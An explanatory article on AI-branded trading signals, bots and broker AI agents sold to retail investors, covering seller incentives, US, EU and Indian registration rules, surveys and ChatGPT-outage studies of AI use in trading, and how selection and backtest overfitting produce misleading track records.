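# AI trading signals sold to retail investors: claims, losses, enforcement and the verification of performance

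## What is sold as an AI trading signal, and which laws cover the seller

A trading signal is an instruction to buy or sell a named asset, such as a share, a currency pair or a crypto token. It often includes an entry price, a target price for taking profit, and a stop, which is the price at which to exit and accept a loss. Retail investors (private people trading their own money) got signals from tip sheets and telephone hotlines long before they got them from software. Many sellers now say that artificial intelligence picks the trades, and during 2026 several large American brokers let AI models place the orders.

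### The products

The oldest form is the signal service, a business that sends signals to paying or recruited followers, who then place the trades themselves. It may use Telegram, Discord, WhatsApp or its own app. Finance Magnates, a trade publication for currency brokers, reports that Telegram channel owners are generally anonymous and post full trade plans, with entry and exit prices, to groups of thousands of followers, most of them bots. A buyer cannot look up an anonymous owner's licence or past complaints.

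A trading bot is software that places trades in a customer's account without asking the customer to approve each one. Some bots run on the customer's own computer. Others run on the seller's servers, which the customer allows to access an account at a broker or crypto exchange. In a 2024 advisory, the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), warned about both bots and signal subscriptions. Promoters were claiming returns of tens of thousands of percent, or win rates of 100 percent, for algorithms supposedly created by AI.

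In copy trading, a platform links the customer's account to another trader's and repeats that trader's orders, scaled to the customer's money. The lead trader may be a person or an algorithm. Customers usually choose a lead trader from a ranking by past return.

The newest products are AI agents in brokers' own apps. An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as placing an order, as well as answer questions. Public began rolling out its version on March 31, 2026, Robinhood opened share trading to agents on May 27, Coinbase followed on June 11 and SoFi in late June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood's first version was for technical users, who had to connect their own agent. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into the app. The customer names an agent, picks a model from OpenAI or another laboratory, and puts money into a separate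 account, which is the only one the agent can access. By default the customer must approve each trade, but can switch this off. A planned feature called Loops will let the agent repeat a standing instruction day and night.

Nobody sells general chatbots as signal services, but many people ask them for stock picks. The answer may not include an entry price or a stop, and it may change if the user asks again the next day. The distinction between chatbots and trading bots has also become less clear. According to The Defiant, ChatGPT or Claude can now execute trades at Coinbase from a separate sub-account, within limits the user sets.

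### From the model to the order

A trading signal might tell subscribers to buy a certain share at $50, with a target of $55 and a stop at $48. It may come from a statistical model trained on past prices, a language model that processes news, or a person reading a chart. The message looks the same in all three cases, which makes AI-washing (false or exaggerated claims that a product or firm uses artificial intelligence) easy to do and hard for a subscriber to detect.

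A follower sees the message twenty minutes later, when the share costs $50.50. She decides how much to buy and places the order through her broker's app. At $50 she would have risked $2 to make $5, so she would have broken even if the signal reached its target before its stop 2 times in 7, or about 29 percent of the time. At $50.50 she risks $2.50 to make $4.50, and the break-even rate rises to 36 percent. Any commission and the spread, the gap between the prices at which she can buy and sell, raise it further. The service enters the trade in its published record at $50, so the record differs from her account even though nobody has cheated.

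A bot cuts the delay to seconds, but it also removes the customer's chance to review the trade and decline it.

### The terms in which sellers state results

In this example, two accounts each start the year with $10,000. One follows signals, and the other holds an index fund, which owns the whole market. The index fund is the benchmark for judging the signals.

| | Signal account | Index fund |
|---|---|---|
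| First quarter | +10% | +6% |
| Second quarter | −20% | −4% |
| Third quarter | +15% | +7% |
| Fourth quarter | +10% | +4% |
| Value at year end | $11,132 | $11,324 |
| Return for the year | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| Largest drawdown | 20% | 4% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.34 | 0.90 |

The return is the gain as a percentage of the starting money. The signal account returned 11.3 percent, less than the benchmark. A drawdown is the fall from an account's highest value to a later low, here from $11,000 to $8,800.

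The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns, which is usually measured by their standard deviation. The signal account's quarterly returns average 3.75 percent, with a standard deviation of 16 percent. If safe government bills pay 1 percent a quarter, the average excess return is 2.75 percent and the quarterly Sharpe ratio is 0.17. Multiplying by the square root of four, the number of quarters in a year, gives a yearly ratio of 0.34. Four quarters of returns are far too few for a reliable ratio, though sellers have quoted ratios based on little more.

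A buyer can't tell from any of these figures when the seller chose the trades. The table is a backtest if the seller picked a rule in December and used past prices to calculate what it would have earned since January, and a live record if the signals went out before each price move. Backtests and model portfolios both count as hypothetical performance, because no real account earned the money.

### Where the seller earns

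The seller's income rarely depends on the customer's return. A subscription seller earns money by selling signals, not from the trades, as the law firm Kanzlei Herfurtner points out. The seller does want renewals, and customers who make money renew. But customers who lose money can be cheap to replace, and an impressive record attracts new ones whether or not anyone's account matches it. A flat fee also takes a larger share of a small account. At $50 a month, the signal account in the table ends the year with $10,532, and its return drops from 11.3 to 5.3 percent.

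"Free" groups get their money from brokers. An introducing broker sends customers to a brokerage in return for either a fixed sum for each recruit who deposits or a share of what the recruit's trading brings in. A contributor to the BabyPips forum thread *Why 'Free' Telegram groups are not actually free* claimed to know several people who run such groups, and to have heard from partnership managers at leading brokerages that this is a recommended way to increase commissions. This is only one person's account, but the incentive follows from the payment terms. A seller paid a fixed sum per recruit has no financial reason to care what happens after the deposit clears.

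A seller who is paid by a broker according to trading volume has an incentive to keep followers trading, whether or not they profit. If the broker pays $4 per trade, 500 followers act on each signal, and the channel posts one signal on each of 20 trading days in a month, the seller earns $40,000 that month. Two signals a day would bring in $80,000. The seller would lose income if followers went broke quickly and stopped trading, but not if they lost money slowly and kept trading.

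Licensed firms have a version of the same conflict but must disclose it in writing. Coinbase runs an AI adviser through a registered subsidiary, Coinbase Advisors, whose *Form CRS* (2026), the summary that US advisers must give retail clients, lists an advisory fee of zero. The firm may instead receive a share of revenue from affiliates that execute the client's trades, and acknowledges that this gives it a reason to steer clients towards them. Robinhood's trading agents come with further charges. Data apps for them cost $5 to $30 a month after a free trial. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers will also pay for AI models by the token, the unit of text a model processes, with one cheaper model free until the end of the year.

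A fee on profits would make the seller's income depend on the customer's gains. US law largely bars registered advisers from charging such a fee to clients who aren't wealthy, on the theory that an adviser who shares the gains but not the losses will take too much risk.

The last source of income is the customer's deposit, which the seller steals. The Belgian financial regulator, the FSMA, has described how this usually works. An advertisement on Facebook or Instagram promises exclusive market analyses and links to a WhatsApp group, where fraudsters hand out tips or promote a fraudulent trading platform. BrokersView's *BaFin Warns of Growing Fraud Scheme Using WhatsApp Trading Groups* (2025) relays a German warning about one such app, called KI-ZEP ("KI" is the German abbreviation for AI), which keeps changing its name. The signals serve to attract customers, and the gains shown on the screen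 encourage larger deposits, though there may be no trades behind them. Fraudsters do use AI to produce fake profiles, video chats and trading sites, as the CFTC (2025) has warned.

### Who must register in the United States

Two bodies of law apply, depending on the asset. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates advice about shares and other securities under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Act defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities, "either directly or through publications or writings". A paid channel for stock signals fits that definition on its face. Advisers must register with the SEC or, if they are small, usually with a state.

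Congress also excluded the publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had several convictions, including for misappropriating a client's funds and stealing from a bank. The SEC revoked his firm's registration and barred him from working with any adviser, but he kept selling newsletters that recommended specific trades. His main newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC sued to stop him and lost. The Court held that the exclusion protects impersonal, disinterested advice offered to the general public on a regular schedule. Lowe's past did not disqualify his newsletters, because the Court read "bona fide" as describing the publication rather than its publisher.

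A person with a fraud record may therefore sell stock tips without a licence, provided that everyone gets the same tips. The justices said the exclusion does not cover "hit and run tipsters", touts, advertised lists of stocks "that are sure to go up", or bulletins issued from time to time in response to market activity. They also thought it significant that the SEC had not shown that Lowe controlled subscribers' money or dealt with them individually about their investments.

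A weekly letter of AI-generated stock picks would probably pass this test. A live alert service has a weaker case. The Court accepted Lowe's newsletters as "regular", though they came out erratically, because nothing suggested that he had timed them to market events. An alert that fires when a price crosses a threshold is timed to a market event. A channel owner is also not disinterested if a broker pays for each recruit. Putting "not financial advice" at the foot of each message doesn't satisfy the test, which concerns what the seller does.

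The CFTC regulates futures and most leveraged currency trading by retail customers, and a person paid to advise on such trading is a commodity trading advisor. In the late 1990s, two federal district courts held that requiring publishers of standardised trading advice to register violated the First Amendment. After these rulings, the CFTC's *Exemption From Registration as a Commodity Trading Advisor* (2000) removed the registration requirement for advisors that neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor advice to their positions or circumstances.

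One of the agency's own illustrations could pass for a description of a modern signal channel. An advisor sends customers daily instructions from a computerised trading system, reacting to the latest market activity, each consisting only of whether to buy or sell a futures contract and where to place a stop. All customers get the same instructions. That advisor is exempt, even if it also telephones customers and meets them in person. The fast reaction to the market that weakens a stock-signal seller's claim to the publisher exclusion does no harm to a seller of futures signals. A channel that covers both shares and gold futures could therefore need a registration for one half of its messages and not for the other. (Crypto signals may fall under either regime or neither, depending on the token and on whether the customer buys it outright or through a derivative.)

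An advisor who tailors advice to clients loses the exemption from registration. In another of the CFTC's examples, an advisor who collects clients' income, assets and risk tolerance and then sends different advice to different groups must register, even though everyone within a group gets the same message. Offering a menu that lets users choose between agricultural and financial futures does not end the exemption.

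Exempt advisors still may not commit fraud, advertise deceptively or handle clients' funds, and they must attach a statement of limitations to hypothetical results. But they are exempt from nearly all the rules that would let an outsider check on them. They do not have to keep records for the agency, and their customers cannot use its procedure for claiming compensation. Judging by a notice in the Federal Register (2007), they do not have to file a claim to the exemption either, so a regulator has no list of them to start from.

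The same distinction applies to sellers of trading bots. A seller resembles a publisher if it sells standard software that customers run themselves, but not if it has authority to trade in their accounts without their specific consent. For futures, the CFTC requires sellers with that authority to register.

The old categories fit AI agents at brokers worst. Roberts reported that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice and likens an agent's suggestion to one from the internet or a friend. According to Finder, Robinhood treats the agents that customers connect as third-party tools that it does not supervise or audit, and under its disclosures the customer assumes all risk for the agents' trades. Coinbase, by contrast, registered its adviser with both regulators. It promises personalised recommendations and requires the customer's approval for every action, but warns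 that outputs may be inaccurate or incomplete.

It is unsettled whether the company that built the model must register. In June 2026 seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC under what circumstances an AI agent or its developer would have to register, and observed that AI firms had so far operated largely outside securities regulation. The SEC's chairman had already said, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and that the agency will not dictate which models they use, but this general principle did not answer the members' question. In October the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

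### Rules on advertising, and other countries

The SEC's Marketing Rule bars registered advisers, and firms that should have registered, from publishing misleading advertisements or factual claims they cannot substantiate. It also sets conditions for using testimonials and performance figures. The rule does not apply to sellers who qualify for the publisher exclusion.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices, which covers claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The ban applies to signal sellers whether or not they are registered. Sellers need evidence for an earnings claim before they make it.

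European Union law also distinguishes personal recommendations from general tips. Under the MiFID II directive, a firm needs a licence to advise clients based on their circumstances, while someone who publishes general tips mainly has to present them fairly and disclose conflicts of interest. European regulators treat the automatic execution of signals in a client's account as portfolio management, which also needs a licence. Finance Magnates reported that in the United Kingdom, whether someone counts as an adviser depends on the type of service, the recipient and the subject of the advice. British law also prohibits a business from inviting the public to invest unless an authorised firm makes or approves the invitation.

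India has the strictest rules for publishers. Its securities regulator, SEBI, requires people who charge for recommendations to buy or sell listed securities to register as research analysts, even if every subscriber receives the same message. Rules from 2025 also require providers of "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see, to register as research analysts.

These duties can be enforced only against a seller who can be found. *Identity fraud on Telegram Messenger* (2023), published by Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, describes a channel called "FXflatforex signals" that used the logo and former address of a supervised German investment firm to invite consumers to transfer money. BaFin did not know who ran the channel. Finance Magnates reported that most regulators could only publish a warning in such cases, and that only Italy's Consob could have internet providers block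 a fraudulent platform's site.

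## How many retail investors use AI for trading

Estimates of the share of retail investors who use AI range from 14 percent to about 80 percent. The low estimate comes from YouGov, a polling company, and covers Americans who invest without a financial adviser. The high one comes from *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey of people aged 18 to 40 by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Surveys only capture what people say they do, so researchers have also studied what investors type into chatbots and how trading changes when ChatGPT goes down.

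### What the surveys asked

By August 2025, 19 percent of retail investors used tools such as ChatGPT to pick or alter investments, up from 13 percent in the third quarter of 2024, according to the broker eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025). The Japan Times reported the widely quoted 13 percent figure as current in September 2025, citing eToro's poll of 11,000 people. The research company Opinium ran the poll in 13 countries and included anyone who held at least one investment product, whether or not they used eToro. Among the 1,000 Americans polled, the share was 30 percent, according to eToro's *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (2025).

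eToro also published much higher numbers, such as 58 percent of Americans and 72 percent of millennials. Those figures combine people who use AI with people who are merely open to using it.

*Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (2026) reports a poll by Investing.com, a market data website, of its own American users. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) is an academic study that surveyed 1,038 investors through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and 1,137 customers of the broker Public. *40% of retail investors use AI for research weekly* (2026) reports a worldwide poll of investors by Finimize, an investing-news company. The table gives each behaviour roughly as the sponsor described it.

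| Survey | Respondents | Date | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eToro | 11,000 investors in 13 countries | August 2025 | Use AI tools to pick or alter investments | 19% |
| eToro, US part | 1,000 investors | August 2025 | The same | 30% |
| Finimize | 2,808 investors worldwide | Published July 2026 | Use AI for research every week | 40% |
| Blankespoor and colleagues | 2,175 investors from Prolific and Public | Published December 2024 | Have used generative AI to process financial information or inform investment decisions | 47% |
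| Investing.com | 938 American users of its site | March 2026 | Have used AI tools to assist with investment decisions | 62% |
| FCA | 666 people in the UK, aged 18 to 40, who invest or would consider it | July 2026 | Have used AI for help with investing | About 80% |

### Why the percentages differ

Chance explains little of the spread, because a random sample of 938 people gives a result within about three percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20.

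The wording of the question matters far more. Investing.com's 62 percent consists of 24 percent who use AI regularly, 27 percent who do so occasionally and 11 percent who have tried it once or twice. Blankespoor and colleagues found that 41 percent of the AI users in their survey rarely used it. Only 32 percent used it at least weekly, which is about 15 percent of everyone surveyed.

Looking up what a price-earnings ratio means also counts as "informing investment decisions". Among the Prolific respondents who used AI, 27 percent had asked it for a recommendation on a financial decision. If Prolific respondents used AI at the same rate as the whole sample, about 13 percent of all Prolific respondents had asked for one. eToro's figure for 2024 was also 13 percent, though the match may be a coincidence.

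The results also depend on who answers the survey. A Fidelity International study, covered in Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026), found that 36 percent of British investors aged 18 to 34 used AI, compared with 5 percent of those over 55. The FCA surveyed nobody over 40 and included people who had not yet invested. Investing.com's respondents had already gone online to look for market data. Blankespoor and colleagues warned that their respondents were probably more comfortable with technology than the typical investor. Public's customers had a chatbot, Alpha, inside their brokerage app.

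Some other figures measure different things. The 49 percent from the consultancy EY, reported in InvestmentNews' *Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions* (2026), covers savings as well as investments. The 32 percent in Opinium's *AI and Investing* is the share of British adults who say they are likely to use AI for guidance.

eToro's survey question comes closest to measuring how many retail investors let AI influence what they buy. The 19 percent figure is more than a year old, and the share has probably risen since. OpenAI could presumably produce a better estimate from its logs, but The Japan Times reported that the company had released no data on how many people use ChatGPT to choose investments.

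About 44 percent of the FCA's respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32 percent mistakenly expected access to Britain's compensation or complaints schemes if AI advice went wrong. More than a third thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone.

### Do users get better results?

In Investing.com's poll, 65 percent of those who had used AI said it had improved their performance in the market, 17 percent of them significantly. This is weak evidence because Investing.com did not report checking anyone's account, and it sells AI stock-picking tools itself.

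Even an honest investor who remembers her returns accurately could be wrong about whether AI helped. Suppose she earned 5 percent in 2023, began consulting ChatGPT, and earned 15 percent in 2024. She would say that her results had improved. But the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 23 percent in 2024, so she would have done better by holding an index fund. To judge whether AI helped, she would need to know what she would have earned without it, which she can't observe. People also remember their successes, and anyone who lost heavily and gave up investing is less likely to still be using Investing.com at the time of the survey.

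### What investors ask chatbots

*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.7 million stock-related queries typed into one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. Two of the researchers described the results in HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*. Queries could fall into more than one group. About 78 percent involved interpretation, such as explaining why something had happened or comparing companies, about 44 percent involved finding information, and 39 percent were broader questions of the sort a newcomer asks about a company or the market. Only 3 percent asked for a summary, although summarising long documents is one of the uses people most expect of these tools.

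American investors asked similar things. Blankespoor and colleagues classified more than 40,000 questions that Public's customers put to Alpha. Customers most often wanted an explanation, as in "How healthy are their margins?" They also frequently asked for lists of stocks that met a criterion, which is closer to asking for a signal.

In the survey, investors with less financial education were more likely to ask AI for a recommendation. When the researchers tried such requests, the chatbots often referred them to analysts' ratings and price targets. Investors may therefore mistake a bank analyst's opinion of a share for the AI's own.

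The Chinese users' questions became more specific over time. If early answers mentioned return on equity, for example, later questions were more likely to use the term. Users were more likely to keep using the platform after short answers, and after answers that correctly predicted which way a share would move. A person whose first few tips prove right, through skill or luck, is thus more likely to become a regular user, which is another reason to discount what regular users say about their results. The researchers said they could not tell whether anyone became a better investor.

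### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Comparing AI users with non-users is a poor way to measure AI's effect, because the two groups already differ in other ways. Active traders, for instance, are more likely to use AI. An outage avoids this problem because it takes ChatGPT away from everyone at once, usually for a technical reason unrelated to the stock market.

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, used 21 outages from 2023 and 2024. The method works as follows:

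1. List the outages. OpenAI publishes the start and end times. The study includes only full outages that overlapped with US trading hours, which lasted between 16 and 390 minutes.
2. Pick out the retail trades. American brokers often route retail orders away from the exchanges, to firms that beat the quoted price by a fraction of a cent. An off-exchange trade at $20.008 therefore counts as a retail purchase, and one at $20.002 as a retail sale.
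3. Find comparison periods. These are the same minutes of the day, for the same stock, on the previous five trading days. An outage on March 20, 2023 began at 12:41 p.m. and outlasted the trading day, so the comparison is with the same afternoon hours on March 13, 14, 16 and 17. (March 15 had an outage of its own.)
4. Estimate the difference in trading, allowing for recent returns, company size, volatility and other things that affect it.
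5. Test other explanations, by dropping days with company news or major economic announcements, and by pretending that each outage happened a day earlier.

Retail trading volume was 5.6 percent lower during outages, and the number of trades was 6.3 percent lower. Excluding the news days barely changed these results. OpenAI's reports indicated a cause for 11 outages, such as a software bug or a power failure, and none of these causes had a plausible connection with the market.

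The pretend outages are less reassuring. They produced no statistically significant fall, but the fall in the number of trades only just missed significance at the 10% level (a t-statistic of −1.64, against −2.40 for the real outages). The sample has 1.6 million observations, but they come from only 21 outages, so a few unusual afternoons could affect the results.

The earlier *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) covered eight ChatGPT outages in 2023. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, total volume fell by roughly 10 percent, and the decline became marked only about half an hour after an outage began, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. The fall was larger in stocks with fresh company news. It was also larger in stocks with more short-term institutional owners, and the study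 included professional investors, so the 10 percent is not a measure of retail use.

The outage method is good evidence that some trading depends on access to ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure how many people use ChatGPT to trade. A 5.6 percent fall in volume could mean that traders responsible for 5.6 percent of volume stopped completely, or that traders responsible for 56 percent of it cut back by a tenth. Some may have waited and traded after ChatGPT came back. Others may have switched to Gemini or Claude, in which case the fall understates how much trading depends on AI. The researchers also don't know what users asked, so they can't distinguish requests for a definition from requests for a stock tip.

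### Better informed, or trading alike?

Some evidence suggests that AI makes retail trades better informed. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study in which Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou used ChatGPT to rate the tone of 19 years of earnings calls, where companies discuss their results. Short sellers, who profit when a share falls and tend to be sophisticated, traded in line with such ratings even before ChatGPT existed. Retail investors began to do so almost immediately after its release, and the pattern nearly disappeared during outages. Some retail investors seem to have gained access to a kind of analysis that only professionals could previously afford.

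Cheng and colleagues also found that AI-assisted trading benefited the market by making share prices more informative over longer periods. During outages, trades moved prices less and returns varied less, which they interpreted as a sign that informed traders were trading less. Ecker and colleagues found that heavier chatbot use was associated with stronger signs of informed trading, but they did not claim that one caused the other.

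Xiaoxue He also found that the price impact of trades and volatility fell during ChatGPT outages, by 15 percent and 9 percent respectively, but interpreted the changes in nearly the opposite way. In this interpretation, both fell because ChatGPT was no longer giving many people similar answers that led them to trade alike. Consistent with this, share prices moved less in step during outages. The strongest market-wide pattern explained 11 percent of the variation in five-minute returns, against 17 percent in the comparison periods.

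Later prices can help distinguish between these readings. If traders have learned something true about a company, the price should stay where they push it, but if they have overreacted, it should reverse. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling was followed by further price falls over the next few minutes and then a rebound within three to five days. This pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages, which favours overreaction.

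The evidence for herding is still weak. The reversal appeared only for selling, and the differences between outages and normal periods were significant only at the 10 percent level. The average imbalance between retail buying and selling, where herding should be most visible, did not change detectably. Xiaoxue He also cites a study by Even-Tov and colleagues of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. During the ban, investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, so ChatGPT may have been helping them to diversify. Their returns relative to a benchmark did not change.

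Both readings may be partly right. Institutions account for much of Cheng and colleagues' results, while Xiaoxue He studied only retail trades in stocks that retail investors trade heavily. More informative prices do not mean that the person asking the chatbot makes money. A signal service carries a more obvious risk of herding than a chatbot because all its followers receive the same instruction at the same time.

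### The agents that brokers opened in 2026

AI agents could also make correlated trades, and Foster and Sherman asked the SEC in June whether it had looked into this. The agents control very little money so far.

Public was the first of the brokers to offer AI agents for trading. As a preliminary step, in November 2025 it began letting customers use AI to build their own stock indexes for a fee of 0.49 percent (Axios, *Public launches AI-powered brokerage*, 2025). It released the agents on March 31, 2026, initially to selected customers (eCommerceNews, *Public rolls out AI agents to automate trading strategies*, 2026).

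Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure* defines an "Agent" as a set of transactions that the customer creates, confirms and submits, so an Agent does less than its name suggests. The customer types an instruction in ordinary language, and an AI model asks for any missing details and turns the instruction into an order with conditions. Once the customer has checked and confirmed the order on screen, Public carries out the trades whenever the conditions are met, without warning the customer or asking again.

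In its launch text, carried in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, Public promised that an agent "only ever does what you tell it to do". Such an agent is closer to a standing order than to a trading signal, because the customer is supposed to supply the idea. Public tells customers that the output is not advice and that they are responsible for any losses, and it does not guarantee the outside data that can trigger a trade. Ritik Malhotra, who runs the wealth manager Savvy Wealth, doubted that many customers could check whether a multi-step strategy was running as intended, according to NiftyTrader (2026).

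Robinhood's agents have more freedom. When it launched them in May, Robinhood (2026) suggested that a customer could have an agent backtest a strategy and then trade on it with real money. The Information reported that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. By late September, Robinhood put the number at over 150,000, or about half a percent of customers.

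Robinhood's chief executive told investors in late October that these accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). If the total was only slightly above $250 million, the average was at most about $1,700 per account, and the accounts held less than a tenth of one percent of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. Most customers with an agent seem to be trying it out with small sums. Robinhood also said that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, but looking up a price would count as a use, so the figure is weak evidence of how much they trade.

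### How many people pay for AI signals

Adoption surveys don't measure how many people pay for AI signals. eToro's 19 percent can include both people who spend $50 a month on a signal channel and people who ask ChatGPT about a share for free. Most of them probably use free or general-purpose tools. In the survey by Blankespoor and colleagues, 75 percent of AI users had used ChatGPT, and in Investing.com's survey, 54 percent of respondents had used a chatbot for investment research.

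Data from sellers and official registers have problems too. A Telegram channel's follower count includes bots and people who never paid. Robinhood did not say how many customers subscribe to its agents' paid data apps. A count based on official registers would miss every seller exempt from registration.

Anyone counting these investors would also have to decide whether to include those misled by AI-washing, such as subscribers who believe they are buying AI signals from a channel whose owner picks the trades by hand.

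## How a worthless signal can show an excellent track record

A seller whose signals predict nothing can still show buyers a long run of correct ones by making many attempts and hiding the failures. The attempts may be predictions sent to different people, or trading bot settings tested on past prices.

### Ten correct predictions in a row

Suppose a seller has 10,240 email addresses. He tells half of the people that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Whatever happens, 5,120 people receive a correct prediction. He drops the rest and does the same with those who remain, which leaves 2,560 people who have seen two correct predictions, then 1,280 who have seen three. After ten rounds and 20,460 messages, ten people have received ten correct predictions in a row, although the seller has not forecast anything.

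One of those ten people might reason that a guesser would get ten out of ten only once in 1,024 attempts. Her arithmetic is right, but she doesn't know about the other 10,230 recipients. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, advise investors to demand a run of successes too long to be worth faking. Each extra round doubles the mailing list, so sending ten people twenty correct predictions in a row would require more than 10 million addresses. A mediocre forecaster could still use the scheme to look better than he is.

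People often tell this as a true story about a stockbroker in Baltimore. In *Betting On Math*, the mathematician Ellenberg found no evidence that it ever happened. The closest case he found was a 2008 television show in which the magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing picks to thousands of Britons until one of them believed in his system. But Ellenberg points out that fund companies legally do something similar. They start many funds in-house, open the ones with good returns to the public and quietly close the others. Once on sale, the funds they kept return about as much as the median fund.

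Suppose a signal seller opens 20 channels and chooses 20 trades for each by tossing a coin. There is about a 70 percent chance that at least one channel will be right 14 times or more. He can then delete the others and advertise a win rate of at least 70 percent. The remaining channel's live record is genuine, but its signals are worthless. Registering signals in advance would expose the trick only if the register included the deleted channels.

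### The best of a thousand backtests

Backtests make the same selection much easier, because the seller can try a strategy on years of past prices in seconds. Even a simple rule has many versions. Suppose a rule buys or sells short on a fixed day of the month and holds for a fixed number of days. With 22 entry days, 20 holding periods and two directions, it has 880 versions.

How good will the best of them look if none has any value? A strategy without skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over one year varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Over longer periods luck has more time to even out, and the standard deviation falls to 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. A thousand one-year backtests of worthless strategies are therefore like a thousand random draws from a bell curve. About one draw in a thousand exceeds 3.09, so the best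 should be somewhere near that. The expected value is a little higher, because the top draw sometimes exceeds 3.09 by a wide margin. Bailey and colleagues give this approximation:

Expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

N is the number of independent trials, Z⁻¹(p) is the value below which a proportion p of draws from the bell curve fall, e is about 2.718, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. For 1,000 trials the sum is 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or about 3.26, compared with a ratio of 0.90 for the index fund in the earlier example.

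The table applies the formula to longer backtests and other numbers of trials.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1-year backtest | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.54 |

A seller with five years of data needs to try only about 45 independent, worthless rules to expect the best one to show a ratio of 1. With two years of data, he needs seven. The 880 combinations above count as far fewer than 880 independent trials, because a rule that buys on the 3rd of the month gives nearly the same results as one that buys on the 4th.

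Customers of copy-trading platforms make this selection themselves. If 1,000 unskilled lead traders trade independently for a year, the best of them should also have a Sharpe ratio of about 3.26, and a customer who sorts by past performance will see that trader first.

Professional investors commonly halve a backtested Sharpe ratio, according to Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* (2015). Bailey and López de Prado object in *Finance Is Not Excused* (2021) that this rule of thumb has no scientific basis. Halving a ratio of 3.26 gives 1.63, which would still look excellent even though the strategy's true ratio is zero.

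Even professionally designed strategies can lose most of their backtested performance after launch. Bailey and López de Prado cite an analysis of the exchange-traded funds launched in the United States between 1993 and 2014. The underlying strategies beat the market by about 5 percent a year in backtests, but by about zero afterwards. Alpha Architect (2018) summarised research on 215 strategies promoted by global investment banks. The median strategy's performance fell by 73 percent once it went live. Overfitting (fitting a strategy to chance patterns in past prices) is probably not the only cause, because competitors may also have copied strategies that really worked.

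An overfitted strategy can also do worse than chance. If prices tend to return to an earlier level after a long move, a rule chosen because it profited from the move will lose money when they return. Bailey and colleagues argue that the usual disclaimer that past performance does not indicate future results is too optimistic in that situation.

In an online trading game run by the investment firm Elm Wealth (2024), the median player in one group lost about 30 percent. But six players replayed the game, noted what stocks and bonds did each day, and then used that record to bet the maximum on every move. They multiplied their starting money by 70,575.

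### Correcting for the number of trials

If a buyer knows how many strategies the seller tried, she can correct for it. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a way to do this. Instead of asking whether a strategy's Sharpe ratio is above zero, the test asks whether it is above the best ratio that the same number of worthless strategies would be expected to produce. The formula is:

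DSR = Z[(SR − H) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, usually a day, and T is the number of periods. H, the hurdle, is the expected best from the earlier formula multiplied by the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios. The last square root adjusts for returns that do not follow a bell curve. Skew is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurt measures how often extreme returns of either kind occur. Z converts the result to a percentage, and the usual pass mark is 95 percent.

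A bot with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 in a three-year daily backtest scores 99.97 percent if the seller tried only that strategy. If it was the best of 10 trials that differ only by luck, it scores 97 percent and still passes. The score falls to 82 percent for the best of 100 and 58 percent for the best of 1,000, but the advertisement would look identical in all four cases.

The number of trials allowed depends heavily on how widely their results vary. Bailey and López de Prado claim in their 2021 article that a ratio of 1 over ten years fails the 95 percent test after only three independent trials. This holds only if the trials' results vary much more than they would by chance. If they differ only by chance, the limit is about nine trials.

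A score of 95 percent also does not mean that the strategy has a 95 percent chance of working. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this misreading among five common errors. Suppose one strategy in a hundred works, and a test passes every good strategy and 5 percent of the worthless ones. The test will then pass about five worthless strategies for each good one.

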